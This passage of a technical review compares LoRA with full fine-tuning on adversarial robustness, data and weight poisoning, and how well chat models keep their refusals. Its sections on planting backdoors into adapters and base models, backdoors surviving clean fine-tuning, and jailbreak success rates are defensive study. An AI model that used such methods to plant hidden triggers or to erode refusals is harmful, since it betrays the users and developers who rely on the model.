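Lv and colleagues also used a small auxiliary network to generate separate LoRA adapters for four kinds of adversarial training, then averaged the adapters into one. The resulting model had a robust accuracy of 50.29%, compared with 49.21% for the best of four fully trained models. Freezing the base weights therefore doesn't limit robustness to the level of ordinary full training. But the result doesn't show that adapters beat full training on equal terms, because the adapter model combined four training methods and each fully trained model used only one.

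In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) trained the full feature extractor on adversarial images and used a low-rank branch to learn from unaltered ones, so the paper does not test whether training only an adapter can make a model robust.

### Training 5% of the original weights

Wang and colleagues think that LoRA restricts the wrong thing. In ordinary adversarial training of ViT-Base, they found that 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the summed gradient magnitude. They concluded that robustness depends on a small set of weights.

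Their method, sparse adversarial fine-tuning, starts with one pass of adversarial training over the data to measure these gradients. It then selects roughly the top 5% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices, fixes that selection, and trains only those weights. It adds no matrices, and the selected weights can change independently of one another.

On ViT-Base, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 41.61%, against 38.63% for LoRA and 41.16% for full training. Even 1% of the weights gave 40.82%. On two other models, the sparse method beat LoRA but not full training:

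| Model | Full | LoRA | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 41.16% | 38.63% | 41.61% |
| ViT-Small | 40.53% | 34.97% | 38.47% |
| Swin-Base | 35.92% | 29.85% | 33.20% |

To test whether the selected weights matter, Wang and colleagues set the top 5% to zero in a fully trained robust model. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the model also needs these weights to classify unaltered images. Zeroing a weight removes its pretrained value as well as the change made during adversarial training. Resetting the weights to their pretrained values would have tested more directly whether those changes made the model robust.

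A second test compared ways of choosing which 5% of the weights to train. Training the weights with large gradients on adversarial images gave 44.41% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.36% for those with large gradients on unaltered images and 11.92% for a random selection. All the runs used the same training schedule, which favours the first group because weights with large gradients move furthest at a fixed learning rate. The other selections may have needed a higher rate.

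The selection was fairly consistent across attacks, with overlaps of 83% to 92% between the sets of weights chosen using four attacks. It was less stable over time, and by the tenth pass over the data, a new selection shared only about 56% of its weights with the original.

### Does robustness need sparse or low-rank updates?

A sparse update changes few weights, while a low-rank update changes few independent directions. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 768 by 768 matrix affects 768 of its 589,824 weights (0.13%) but can be a full-rank update, whereas a rank-1 update can change every weight. Either method may therefore be unable to make an update that the other makes easily.

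Wang and colleagues argue that robustness needs sparse updates. Their strongest evidence is that the sparse method beats LoRA on all three models while training fewer parameters. They also tried DoRA, a LoRA variant that separates the pretrained weights' magnitude from their direction and applies the low-rank update to the direction. DoRA reached 40.29%, below the sparse method, and they took this as a sign that low rank itself is the problem.

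DoRA, though, closed about two-thirds of LoRA's gap to full training. Its trained magnitudes rescale different parts of W0 by different factors, which can produce a full-rank change, much as new normalisation scales would. This is consistent with low rank being a problem, but the remedy may be a few hundred scaling factors per layer rather than a sparse selection of weights.

Step size is another possible explanation. The sparse method moves each selected weight exactly as far as full training would at the same learning rate, whereas LoRA's steps also depend on A, B and the scaling factor. A learning rate that suits full training should therefore also suit the sparse method, but not necessarily LoRA. However, the sparse method doesn't always match full training. With MART, an objective that emphasises misclassified images, it reached 40.50% on ViT-Base, compared with 44.73% for full training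 and 38.00% for LoRA.

A more direct test would take the weight change from full adversarial training and compress it in two ways, once by keeping only its largest entries and once by keeping only its strongest rank-1 components, with the same number of parameters in each. The version that kept more robustness would show whether the change is better described as sparse or low-rank, and the learning rate could not affect the comparison.

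### Attacks on shifted data

LoRA did better when Wang and colleagues attacked their trained models on images unlike the training set. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 has ImageNet images of the same classes. The datasets whose names end in C add blur, noise and other corruptions, here at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under PGD.

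| Test images | Full, no attack | LoRA, no attack | Sparse, no attack | Full, PGD | LoRA, PGD | Sparse, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.80% | 66.50% | 70.00% | 25.05% | 27.10% | 28.20% |
| CINIC-10 | 60.62% | 56.77% | 59.05% | 22.54% | 23.32% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 69.58% | 65.50% | 68.29% | 25.21% | 26.79% | 27.86% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 43.81% | 41.80% | 43.77% | 11.37% | 11.43% | 12.49% |
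| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 19.50% | 16.99% | 17.73% | 2.57% | 0.88% | 2.79% |

LoRA has higher robust accuracy than full training on the first four test sets, but lower accuracy without an attack on all five. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, full training had the higher accuracy under PGD, at 43.60% compared with 41.58% for LoRA. The robustness from full training may be more closely fitted to the training images. But the differences are small. LoRA leads by only 0.06 points on CIFAR-100-C, and CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so a 2-point difference there could easily be due to chance.

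### Why do two studies disagree about TinyImageNet?

Yuan et al. and Wang et al. both trained ViT-Base with rank-32 LoRA on TinyImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes at low resolution. Their results differ widely.

| Study | Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | full | 44.79% | 22.07% | 50.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LoRA | 45.12% | 18.42% | 59.2% |
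| Wang and colleagues | full | 58.82% | 14.92% | 74.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA | 55.53% | 4.89% | 91.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | sparse | 54.40% | 14.34% | 73.6% |

LoRA kept 83% of full training's robust accuracy in the first study and 33% in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that low-rank updates become inadequate when the new task is far from the pretraining data, but they pretrained on ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's images. Both studies used a rank of 32, so rank can't explain the difference either.

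Image size is one difference. Yuan and colleagues enlarged the pictures to about 224 pixels across, the usual size for this model, while Wang and colleagues used 64 pixels and smaller patches. This may help explain why even full training was much less robust in Wang and colleagues' study, but it doesn't obviously explain why LoRA's robustness fell so much more.

The learning rates differ far more. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full training and 5 for LoRA, a ratio of 50, while Wang and colleagues state a single rate of 0.04. Both used stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not rescale gradients. With the default initialisation and s = 1, the average first LoRA step at rank 32 in a layer of width 768 is 72 times smaller than a full fine-tuning step at the same rate. Yuan and colleagues' higher LoRA rate nearly cancels this gap, but a single rate leaves it in place. The gap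 narrows as B grows, but LoRA may still have been far from fully trained after 40 passes.

That makes tuning the likelier cause of the collapse, but the published details aren't enough to confirm it. The second study's appendix contains no learning-rate search for LoRA and no separate rates for each method. Neither study gives a scaling factor, and a large one could compensate for a low rate. That may be why Lv and colleagues got good results on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.1 for both methods. Rerunning the second study's LoRA model at several higher rates would show whether low rank contributed much to its failure.

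### Vision-language models

AdvLoRA, from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), changes the adapter's starting values. It groups the columns of each pretrained matrix into as many clusters as the adapter's rank. It fills one adapter matrix with the cluster centres and the other with the distances from each column to each centre, then adjusts both until their product is close to the pretrained matrix. A trainable factor, apparently starting at 0.001, scales this product down so that it changes the network little at first.

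The AdvLoRA experiments used BLIP, a model that matches pictures and videos to text. Each score below is the percentage of searches that found a correct match in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over those three cutoffs and both search directions. The attack took three PGD steps and could change each pixel by up to one brightness level.

| Dataset | LoRA, ordinary training | LoRA, adversarial training | Full, adversarial training | AdvLoRA, adversarial training |
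|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO (pictures) | 58.44 | 57.71 | 73.65 | 76.12 |
| Flickr30K (pictures) | 75.28 | 76.82 | 76.02 | 78.75 |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 25.30 | 38.83 | 39.90 | 62.28 |
| DiDeMo (videos) | 52.48 | 54.22 | 50.25 | 58.06 |

AdvLoRA did best on all four datasets. Default LoRA beat full fine-tuning on two of them, nearly tied on MSR-VTT and lost by 16 points on MSCOCO. Adversarial training there left LoRA slightly worse under attack than ordinary training had, so the adapter had probably learned very little. Ji and colleagues list one learning rate per dataset. For the image datasets it is 0.00001, which is low for LoRA.

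AdvLoRA's new initialisation accounts for most of its advantage on DiDeMo, where its parts were added one at a time. Clustering raised the score from 54.22 to 55.83, adjusting the product of the adapter matrices towards the pretrained weights W0 raised it to 57.53, and training the scaling factor raised it to 58.01. Starting the adapter with pretrained knowledge thus seems to have made it easier to train for robustness, although it also gave the adapter more of that knowledge to overwrite. A higher learning rate might have given default LoRA the same benefit.

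The fully trained model scored 71.65 on unaltered images, lower than its score under attack on either image dataset, which casts some doubt on the comparison with full training. An attack should not raise a model's score, so the scores may come from different runs, or one may be wrong.

Training only the adapter has also made CLIP more robust. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, *DAC-LoRA* (2025) reports adversarial accuracy of 29.19% after ordinary LoRA training, 61.01% after PGD training and 72.86% after training with attacks whose difficulty gradually changes. In some other settings, plain PGD training was unstable and badly damaged the model's performance.

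### Language models

Words can't change by tiny amounts, so adversarial training of language models often perturbs the numbers inside the model instead. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of this approach on classifiers for IMDB film reviews. They attacked 100 reviews per model with GCG, which uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text.

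| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, full, hidden layer perturbed | ASR, full, trained on altered text | ASR, LoRA, input embeddings perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 19% | 19% |

LoRA removed most of the vulnerability in every model. The best full-parameter method did better, particularly on Qwen, but it perturbed a different part of the network. It altered only the last 20 tokens, close to where GCG adds its string. He, Lin and colleagues also used a search to choose its layer and perturbation size. The LoRA models had a base compressed to 4 bits per weight, and there is no mention of a similar search for them. The other full-parameter method did no better than LoRA on two models and much worse on Llama, so the choice of training attack can matter more than which weights are trained.

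Defences for chat models also use LoRA to save computation. For example, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes adversarial training with adapters on the embedding layer and on the query and key matrices in attention. The operator can adjust the strength of such a defence after training by multiplying the adapter by a constant. When *MixAT* (2025) tested this on the chat model Zephyr-7B, larger constants made attacks less successful but the model less useful. With constants above 1, the model refused too many harmless requests, while constants between 0.5 and 1 kept it robust with little loss of usefulness.

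## How do the two methods differ when the data or the base model is poisoned?

When an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data, LoRA usually picks it up less readily than full fine-tuning. When the backdoor is already in the base model, LoRA is much worse at removing it. Both results make sense if LoRA changes the model less. Studies disagree about a cruder kind of poisoning, in which some of the training labels are wrong.

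Liang and colleagues made the main comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on poisoned training data. They also varied the random initialisation of LoRA's A matrix to test their theory that its variance matters.

### A kernel for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the model's output on another. It is the inner product of the gradients that the two inputs produce.

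For a single layer, the kernel follows from the weight changes in the first training step, −η g xᵀ for full fine-tuning and −ηs² g xᵀAᵀA for LoRA. Multiplying these by a second input x′ gives the change in the layer's output on x′. Without the shared factor −ηg, this leaves

full fine-tuning: K = xᵀ I x′

LoRA: K = s² xᵀ AᵀA x′

where I is the identity matrix. Liang and colleagues leave out s, which amounts to setting it to 1. In the earlier example with A = (0.6, 0.3), K for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 under full fine-tuning and 0.18 under LoRA.

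All k eigenvalues of the identity matrix are 1, so full fine-tuning responds equally to every input direction. LoRA's AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, and at the default variance of 1/(3k) each is about 1/3. In a layer of width 768 at rank 8, the average eigenvalue over all 768 directions is 8/(3 × 768), or about 0.0035.

Liang and colleagues argue that this makes backdoors harder to plant. A backdoor requires the model to respond differently to the same text with and without the trigger, which is difficult to learn if the two versions produce similar gradients. Flipped labels interfere with what the model learns from correct examples, so similar gradients should make them more harmful. The adapter's rank affects how similar the gradients are. After passing through a random A of rank 8, two orthogonal inputs typically have a cosine of about ±0.35, compared with only about ±0.04 at rank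 512. The argument from the kernel to the two attacks is informal and needs experiments to support it.

### Planted triggers and flipped labels

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six two-class GLUE tasks, with five seeds per setting. In one attack, they flipped the labels of a random share of the training texts. In the other, a backdoor attack, they added a trigger to some training texts and gave all of those the same label. They measured accuracy on test texts containing the trigger. This accuracy falls if the backdoor works.

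LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when labels were flipped, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew. The gap was small on SST-2 and larger on QNLI and QQP. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning against planted triggers, by up to 30% on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP. The two did about equally well on CoLA, which tests the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Both methods kept their normal accuracy on texts without the trigger.

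They also tried four more backdoor attacks and reported the accuracy that remained.

| Backdoor attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers together | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Poisoned texts keep their correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |

LoRA does better than full fine-tuning in every comparison, but by less than 2 points in two of them. The attack through the instruction worked against both methods, and the models gave nearly every text the attacker's label.

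A test on Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model, gave similar but weaker results. The three backdoors worked 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/99, which suggests the test used 99 prompts. The gaps would then be six, four and two prompts, so they could be due to chance.

### Rank and initial variance

Liang and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 512. Raising the rank reduced the harm from flipped labels and made backdoors more effective, as their theory predicts. On SST-2, flipped labels did noticeably more harm below rank 16. Rank hardly affected accuracy when the training data were clean.

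They also set the variance of A's entries to 1/k times a factor between 0.001 and 2; the default factor is 1/3. A smaller variance made backdoors less effective and the results more consistent between seeds. It barely changed the harm from flipped labels, although the theory predicts an increase. In a smaller test with a different random distribution and 0.15% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.5% as the factor rose from 0.33 to 2. The standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points at a factor of 2, so that test is weak evidence by itself.

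In their rank experiment, Liang and colleagues changed the learning rate as well as the rank, using 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and 0.000003 for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. If they kept α at its default of 16, the scaling factor s also fell, from 4 at rank 4 to about 0.03 at rank 512. Either the learning rate or the scaling factor could affect how thoroughly a model learns a trigger or a wrong label.

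### Where the theory breaks down

In a very wide layer, LoRA's kernel matches that of full fine-tuning only on average when the rank equals the width k and the entries of A have variance 1/k, although Liang and colleagues state that the two kernels become identical. Each entry of AᵀA approaches the matching entry of the identity matrix, but the small errors in its k² entries add up, and its eigenvalues spread between 0 and 4 however wide the layer is. About a fifth of them are below 0.1, so even full-rank LoRA would at first learn more than ten times more slowly than full fine-tuning in those directions. An orthogonal A would make AᵀA exactly equal to the identity matrix.

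Leaving out the scaling factor s also changes the result. At rank 8 with α = 16, s is 2, which makes the kernel four times larger and raises its nonzero eigenvalues from about 1/3 to about 4/3. LoRA would then initially learn faster than full fine-tuning in the eight corresponding directions at the same learning rate. The theory's claim that LoRA is never stronger in any direction therefore fails at the default settings of the experiments. But LoRA still starts with only eight directions, compared with 1,024 in a layer of BERT-large.

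The most serious problem is that the theory treats the kernel as fixed during training. Write b for the row of B that produces one of the layer's outputs. Once B is no longer zero, LoRA's kernel for that output is

K = s² (xᵀ AᵀA x′ + |b|² xᵀx′)

The second term has the same form as the kernel of full fine-tuning and covers every input direction. It matches the average strength of the first term once the entries of B are about as large as the initial entries of A. In BERT-large, under Adam at a learning rate of 0.00003, that takes about 600 steps in the same direction, and training lasted up to 10,000 steps. A also changes during training. In their conference slides, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the fixed-kernel assumption, and they think this is why initial variance had so little effect on flipped labels.

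### Conflicting results on flipped labels

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, found that LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning to randomly flipped labels. They trained BERT on SST-5 (film reviews in five grades from negative to positive) and BANKING77 (bank customers' questions in 77 categories). The table gives the best test accuracy during training and the average over the last few passes through the data.

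| Dataset, share of labels flipped | Full, best | Full, end | LoRA, best | LoRA, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77, 20% | 88.8% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| BANKING77, 60% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

The two methods mostly reach similar best accuracies. The large gaps appear at the end of training, after full fine-tuning has had time to memorise the wrong labels. LoRA memorised fewer wrong labels, but they interfered more with its learning from correct examples.

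The length of training may explain why the two studies disagree. A run of 10,000 steps with 8 texts per step covers 80,000 texts. QNLI has about 105,000 training texts and QQP about 364,000, so if Liang and colleagues used the full datasets, their training never repeated a text. A model can hardly memorise a wrong label from one exposure. Full fine-tuning would then have avoided the damage that occurred in the longer runs, while LoRA would still have had trouble learning from the correct examples. Running both methods for one pass over the data and for many, with learning rates tuned separately, would test this.

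Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers a theory of why LoRA should resist mislabelled data. A rank-r change to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. For a 768 by 768 matrix, that is 12,224 at rank 8, compared with 589,824 for full fine-tuning. With enough training examples, a LoRA adapter therefore can't fit every possible set of labels. This count is for one matrix, and a model with adapters in many layers can memorise more. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but he did use the rank limit to detect mislabelled examples. He trained one adapter at rank 4 and another at rank 16, then flagged the examples that only the larger one could fit. On news articles with 30% of the labels flipped, about 91% of the flagged examples were mislabelled, and the method found about 91% of all the mislabelled examples.

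### Low rank as a defence against backdoors

A low rank gives only limited protection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes adapters trained for Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect prompt injections, instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. With the same small amount of poisoned data, the backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 95% to 97% at every rank, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports the same trend in a model that writes code, where the trigger produced more insecure code as the rank rose from 4 to 32.

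People often download adapters trained by strangers, so Lelle also looked for ways to detect poisoned ones. One test adds many phrases to the inputs and checks for unusual changes in the adapter's answers. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some phrases shared words with the trigger. When none did, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A second test uses only how the size of the update varies across the adapted layers. It was perfect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did little better than chance on the 7-billion-parameter version, so it would need recalibrating for each base model.

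### When the base model already has a backdoor

A user may also start from a base model that someone else has poisoned and fine-tune it on clean data. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes the backdoor. They planted backdoors using one dataset, then fine-tuned the models on a clean dataset for a similar task. Full fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor, but LoRA usually left it almost intact. They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, in which full fine-tuning weakens the link the model learned between the trigger and the attacker's label.

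In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) extended the comparison to PiSSA and their own method, RoRA. The table gives the share of triggered SST-2 film reviews that still received the attacker's label after clean fine-tuning.

| Base model | Trigger | Full | LoRA | PiSSA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 42.6% | 7.5% |
| BERT | fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
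| RoBERTa | rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 84.8% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa | fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA | rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |

Luong and Chen copied the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, but for PiSSA and RoRA they report the best of several runs, which favours those two methods. This does not affect the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is 22 to 32 points on BERT and 66 to 86 points on RoBERTa and LLaMA.

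Full fine-tuning isn't a reliable remedy either. Averaged over SST-2, CoLA and a set of customer reviews, the backdoors worked 63% of the time after full fine-tuning, 98% after LoRA and 92% after PiSSA. On CoLA, the rate after full fine-tuning was at least 98% for every model and trigger. Some of that may not be due to the backdoor, because the attacker's label on CoLA appears to be "ungrammatical" and adding a nonsense word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Testing a model without a backdoor on the same sentences would show how much this matters.

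The backdoor survived in most cases under PiSSA too, even though PiSSA trains the strongest part of each pretrained matrix. Some of the backdoor may be in the weights that PiSSA freezes. Clean data also contain no triggers, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to stop responding to triggers, whichever weights it can change.

### Why the backdoor survives

Luong and Chen think LoRA's main problem is the strength and direction of its update, more than its rank. Suppose the poisoned weights give the attacker's label a lead of 4 points on a triggered text, and the adapter adds 0.5 points for the correct label. The attacker's label still leads by 3.5 points. Making the adapter more than eight times stronger would reverse the answer without changing the rank.

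For a single linear layer, they derive a scaling factor above which the correct label should win:

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update BA. The other terms are fractions: ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl is how strongly the update supports the correct label, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can weaken that support. If σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.6 and ρ_tr = 0.1, then s* is 20.

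The proof assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd but then mistakenly uses ρ_bd as an upper limit, so a stronger backdoor could survive above s*. Replacing ρ_bd with 1, its largest possible value, gives a threshold that is always sufficient (40 in the example).

The experiments support the general idea. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer examined. When a trained LLaMA adapter was scaled up, the backdoor kept working at moderate strengths, then quickly stopped working as the scaling increased. At a scaling factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary text also fell. Xie and Alanwar saw similar damage when they multiplied trained adapters by 4. Strengthening an adapter enough to remove a backdoor can therefore also destroy useful abilities.

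### RoRA and other defences

RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation) is designed to strengthen the update without that damage. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the contribution from the pretrained weights, so the adapter must learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the pretrained weights' singular directions, some of which may respond to the trigger. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained matrix.

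On SST-2, RoRA reduced the attack success rate to between 2% and 17% and kept clean accuracy close to LoRA's. It was less effective on CoLA, where the fixed-sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. Adding RoRA to PiSSA reduced that trigger's success rate on customer reviews from 97% to 31% on RoBERTa, but only from 99% to 94% on LLaMA.

Random dropping seems to account for much of the reduction in attack success. For LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, dropping alone reduced the success rate from 100% to 23%, the overlap penalty alone reduced it to 77%, and the full method reduced it to 2%. When a square pretrained matrix has full rank, its singular directions span the whole space, so the overlap penalty as written becomes an ordinary penalty on the size of A and B. To steer the adapter away from particular directions, the penalty would have to cover only some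 of the singular directions, such as the strongest.

Choosing the settings could be difficult. When Luong and Chen dropped 5% of the pretrained contribution instead of 10%, the backdoor still worked on LLaMA 54% of the time. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often the backdoor works and might choose a setting that leaves it in place.

Zhao and colleagues try to detect triggered inputs instead of repairing the model. They train a second copy of the poisoned model on clean texts with random labels. This lowers the copy's confidence on ordinary texts, but its confidence stays high on texts with the trigger, so the system rejects any input on which the copy is very confident. For BERT with the rare-word trigger, this defence reduced the attack success rate after LoRA from 99.7% to 7.9%, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.0%.

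### How a small update explains both results

Suppose a trigger changes the model's answer whenever it adds more than 2 points to the score of the attacker's label. Suppose also that a small update can change the amount the trigger adds by 1 point, and a large update can change it by 3.

| Situation | Before training | After a small update | After a large update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model, poisoned data | 0 | 1, backdoor fails | 3, backdoor works |
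| Poisoned base model, clean data | 4 | 3, backdoor works | 1, backdoor fails |

LoRA's small update leaves the model closer to how it started, which helps if the base model was clean and hurts if it was poisoned. The example simplifies the poisoned case, because training on clean data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of learning the task. That side effect may have been too weak on CoLA, where full fine-tuning had poor results.

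LoRA doesn't always make small updates. A higher rank, learning rate or scaling factor can make it learn a planted trigger completely, as it did at rank 16 in Lelle's experiment. The user's options also depend on where the backdoor is. If the adapter is still separate, deleting it removes a backdoor learned from poisoned fine-tuning data, along with the new skill, but a backdoor in the base model remains because deleting the adapter restores that model exactly.

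## Do chat models keep their refusals better under LoRA?

LoRA does not reliably preserve a chat model's refusals. Even on harmless data, LoRA training has weakened refusals in some models and strengthened them in others. The clearest comparisons with full fine-tuning concern teaching a model to refuse more, not preserving the refusals it already has. In these comparisons, the model usually loses less of its general ability with LoRA, though LoRA sometimes teaches refusal less thoroughly.

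### Refusals as something to lose

A pretrained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on instructions, preferred answers and refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) describes this further training as the only stage in which developers explicitly introduce safety. A chat model therefore has a protective behaviour to lose, unlike the ordinary image classifiers that had no robustness at 8/255.

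Full fine-tuning can overwrite the chat model's weights. LoRA leaves them unchanged, but the adapter can outweigh their effect. Refusals can weaken even if the new data contains nothing harmful. If every training example shows the model answering a question, the loss does not reward it for still refusing when it should.

Fine-tuning may not remove refusals completely. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. It concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it.

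### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*SaLoRA* (2025) tested four chat models on harmful prompts before and after training them on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. LoRA made all four less safe, and so did PiSSA, which starts the adapter with part of the pretrained weights instead of random values. The loss of safety therefore doesn't depend on the random start.

In other studies, LoRA sometimes made models safer. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that safety did not change in a consistent direction across several light fine-tuning methods, although LoRA often made Mistral safer.

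Training settings explain some of the disagreement. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that training Llama-3 on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised the attack success rate by only about 3%. Higher learning rates made the model less safe and less useful. *DataRx* (2026) found that a higher learning rate generally improved accuracy on the new task, so a user who tunes for accuracy may pick a rate that harms safety. Mistral, the least safe model at the start, became much less safe even at the lower rate of 0.00002. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame many of these safety losses on poor training choices. They started with 16% unsafe replies and reduced that share by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

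None of these results compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. They show that LoRA's frozen weights do not guarantee that refusals survive.

### Measuring safety together with capability

A fine-tuned model can look safe because it has learned very little. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should set a capability goal before comparing safety. They trained four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested every saved version with 1,840 unsafe requests. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text, to judge the replies.

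Safe LoRA subtracts an unaligned model's weights from the chat model's to find directions associated with safety. It then projects the trained adapter's update onto those directions wherever the two differ too much. The table shows the results of LoRA and Safe LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions.

| Version | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.07% | 5.11% |
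| LoRA, most accurate | 74.07% | 3.62% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 67.73% | 3.29% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 69.93% | 6.72% |

Safe LoRA's safest version beats LoRA on safety by about 6 requests out of 1,840, but LoRA's most accurate version is both safer and more accurate than Safe LoRA's most accurate version.

The same problem could affect a comparison with full fine-tuning. Suppose full fine-tuning reaches 80% accuracy with 8% harmful replies, while LoRA reaches 70% with 6%. LoRA looks safer, but its rate of harmful replies might exceed 8% by the time it reaches 80% accuracy. The rate could also fall with further training, because harmful replies often increased during the first one or two passes over the data and then decreased.

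A model can also lose the ability to hold a conversation. After training on ARC, which requires one-letter answers, Qwen-3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% in the most accurate version. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies alongside their safety.

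Measured safety also depends on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Tests also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, classifiers trained to spot unsafe prompts flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while an 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions flagged 2–3%.

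### Teaching refusals with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on about 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. The table shows how often unfamiliar jailbreaks from one test still worked, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

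| Model | Refusal training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.70% | 56.81% | 10.0% |
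| Mistral-7B | full | 0.00% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36% | 12.6% |

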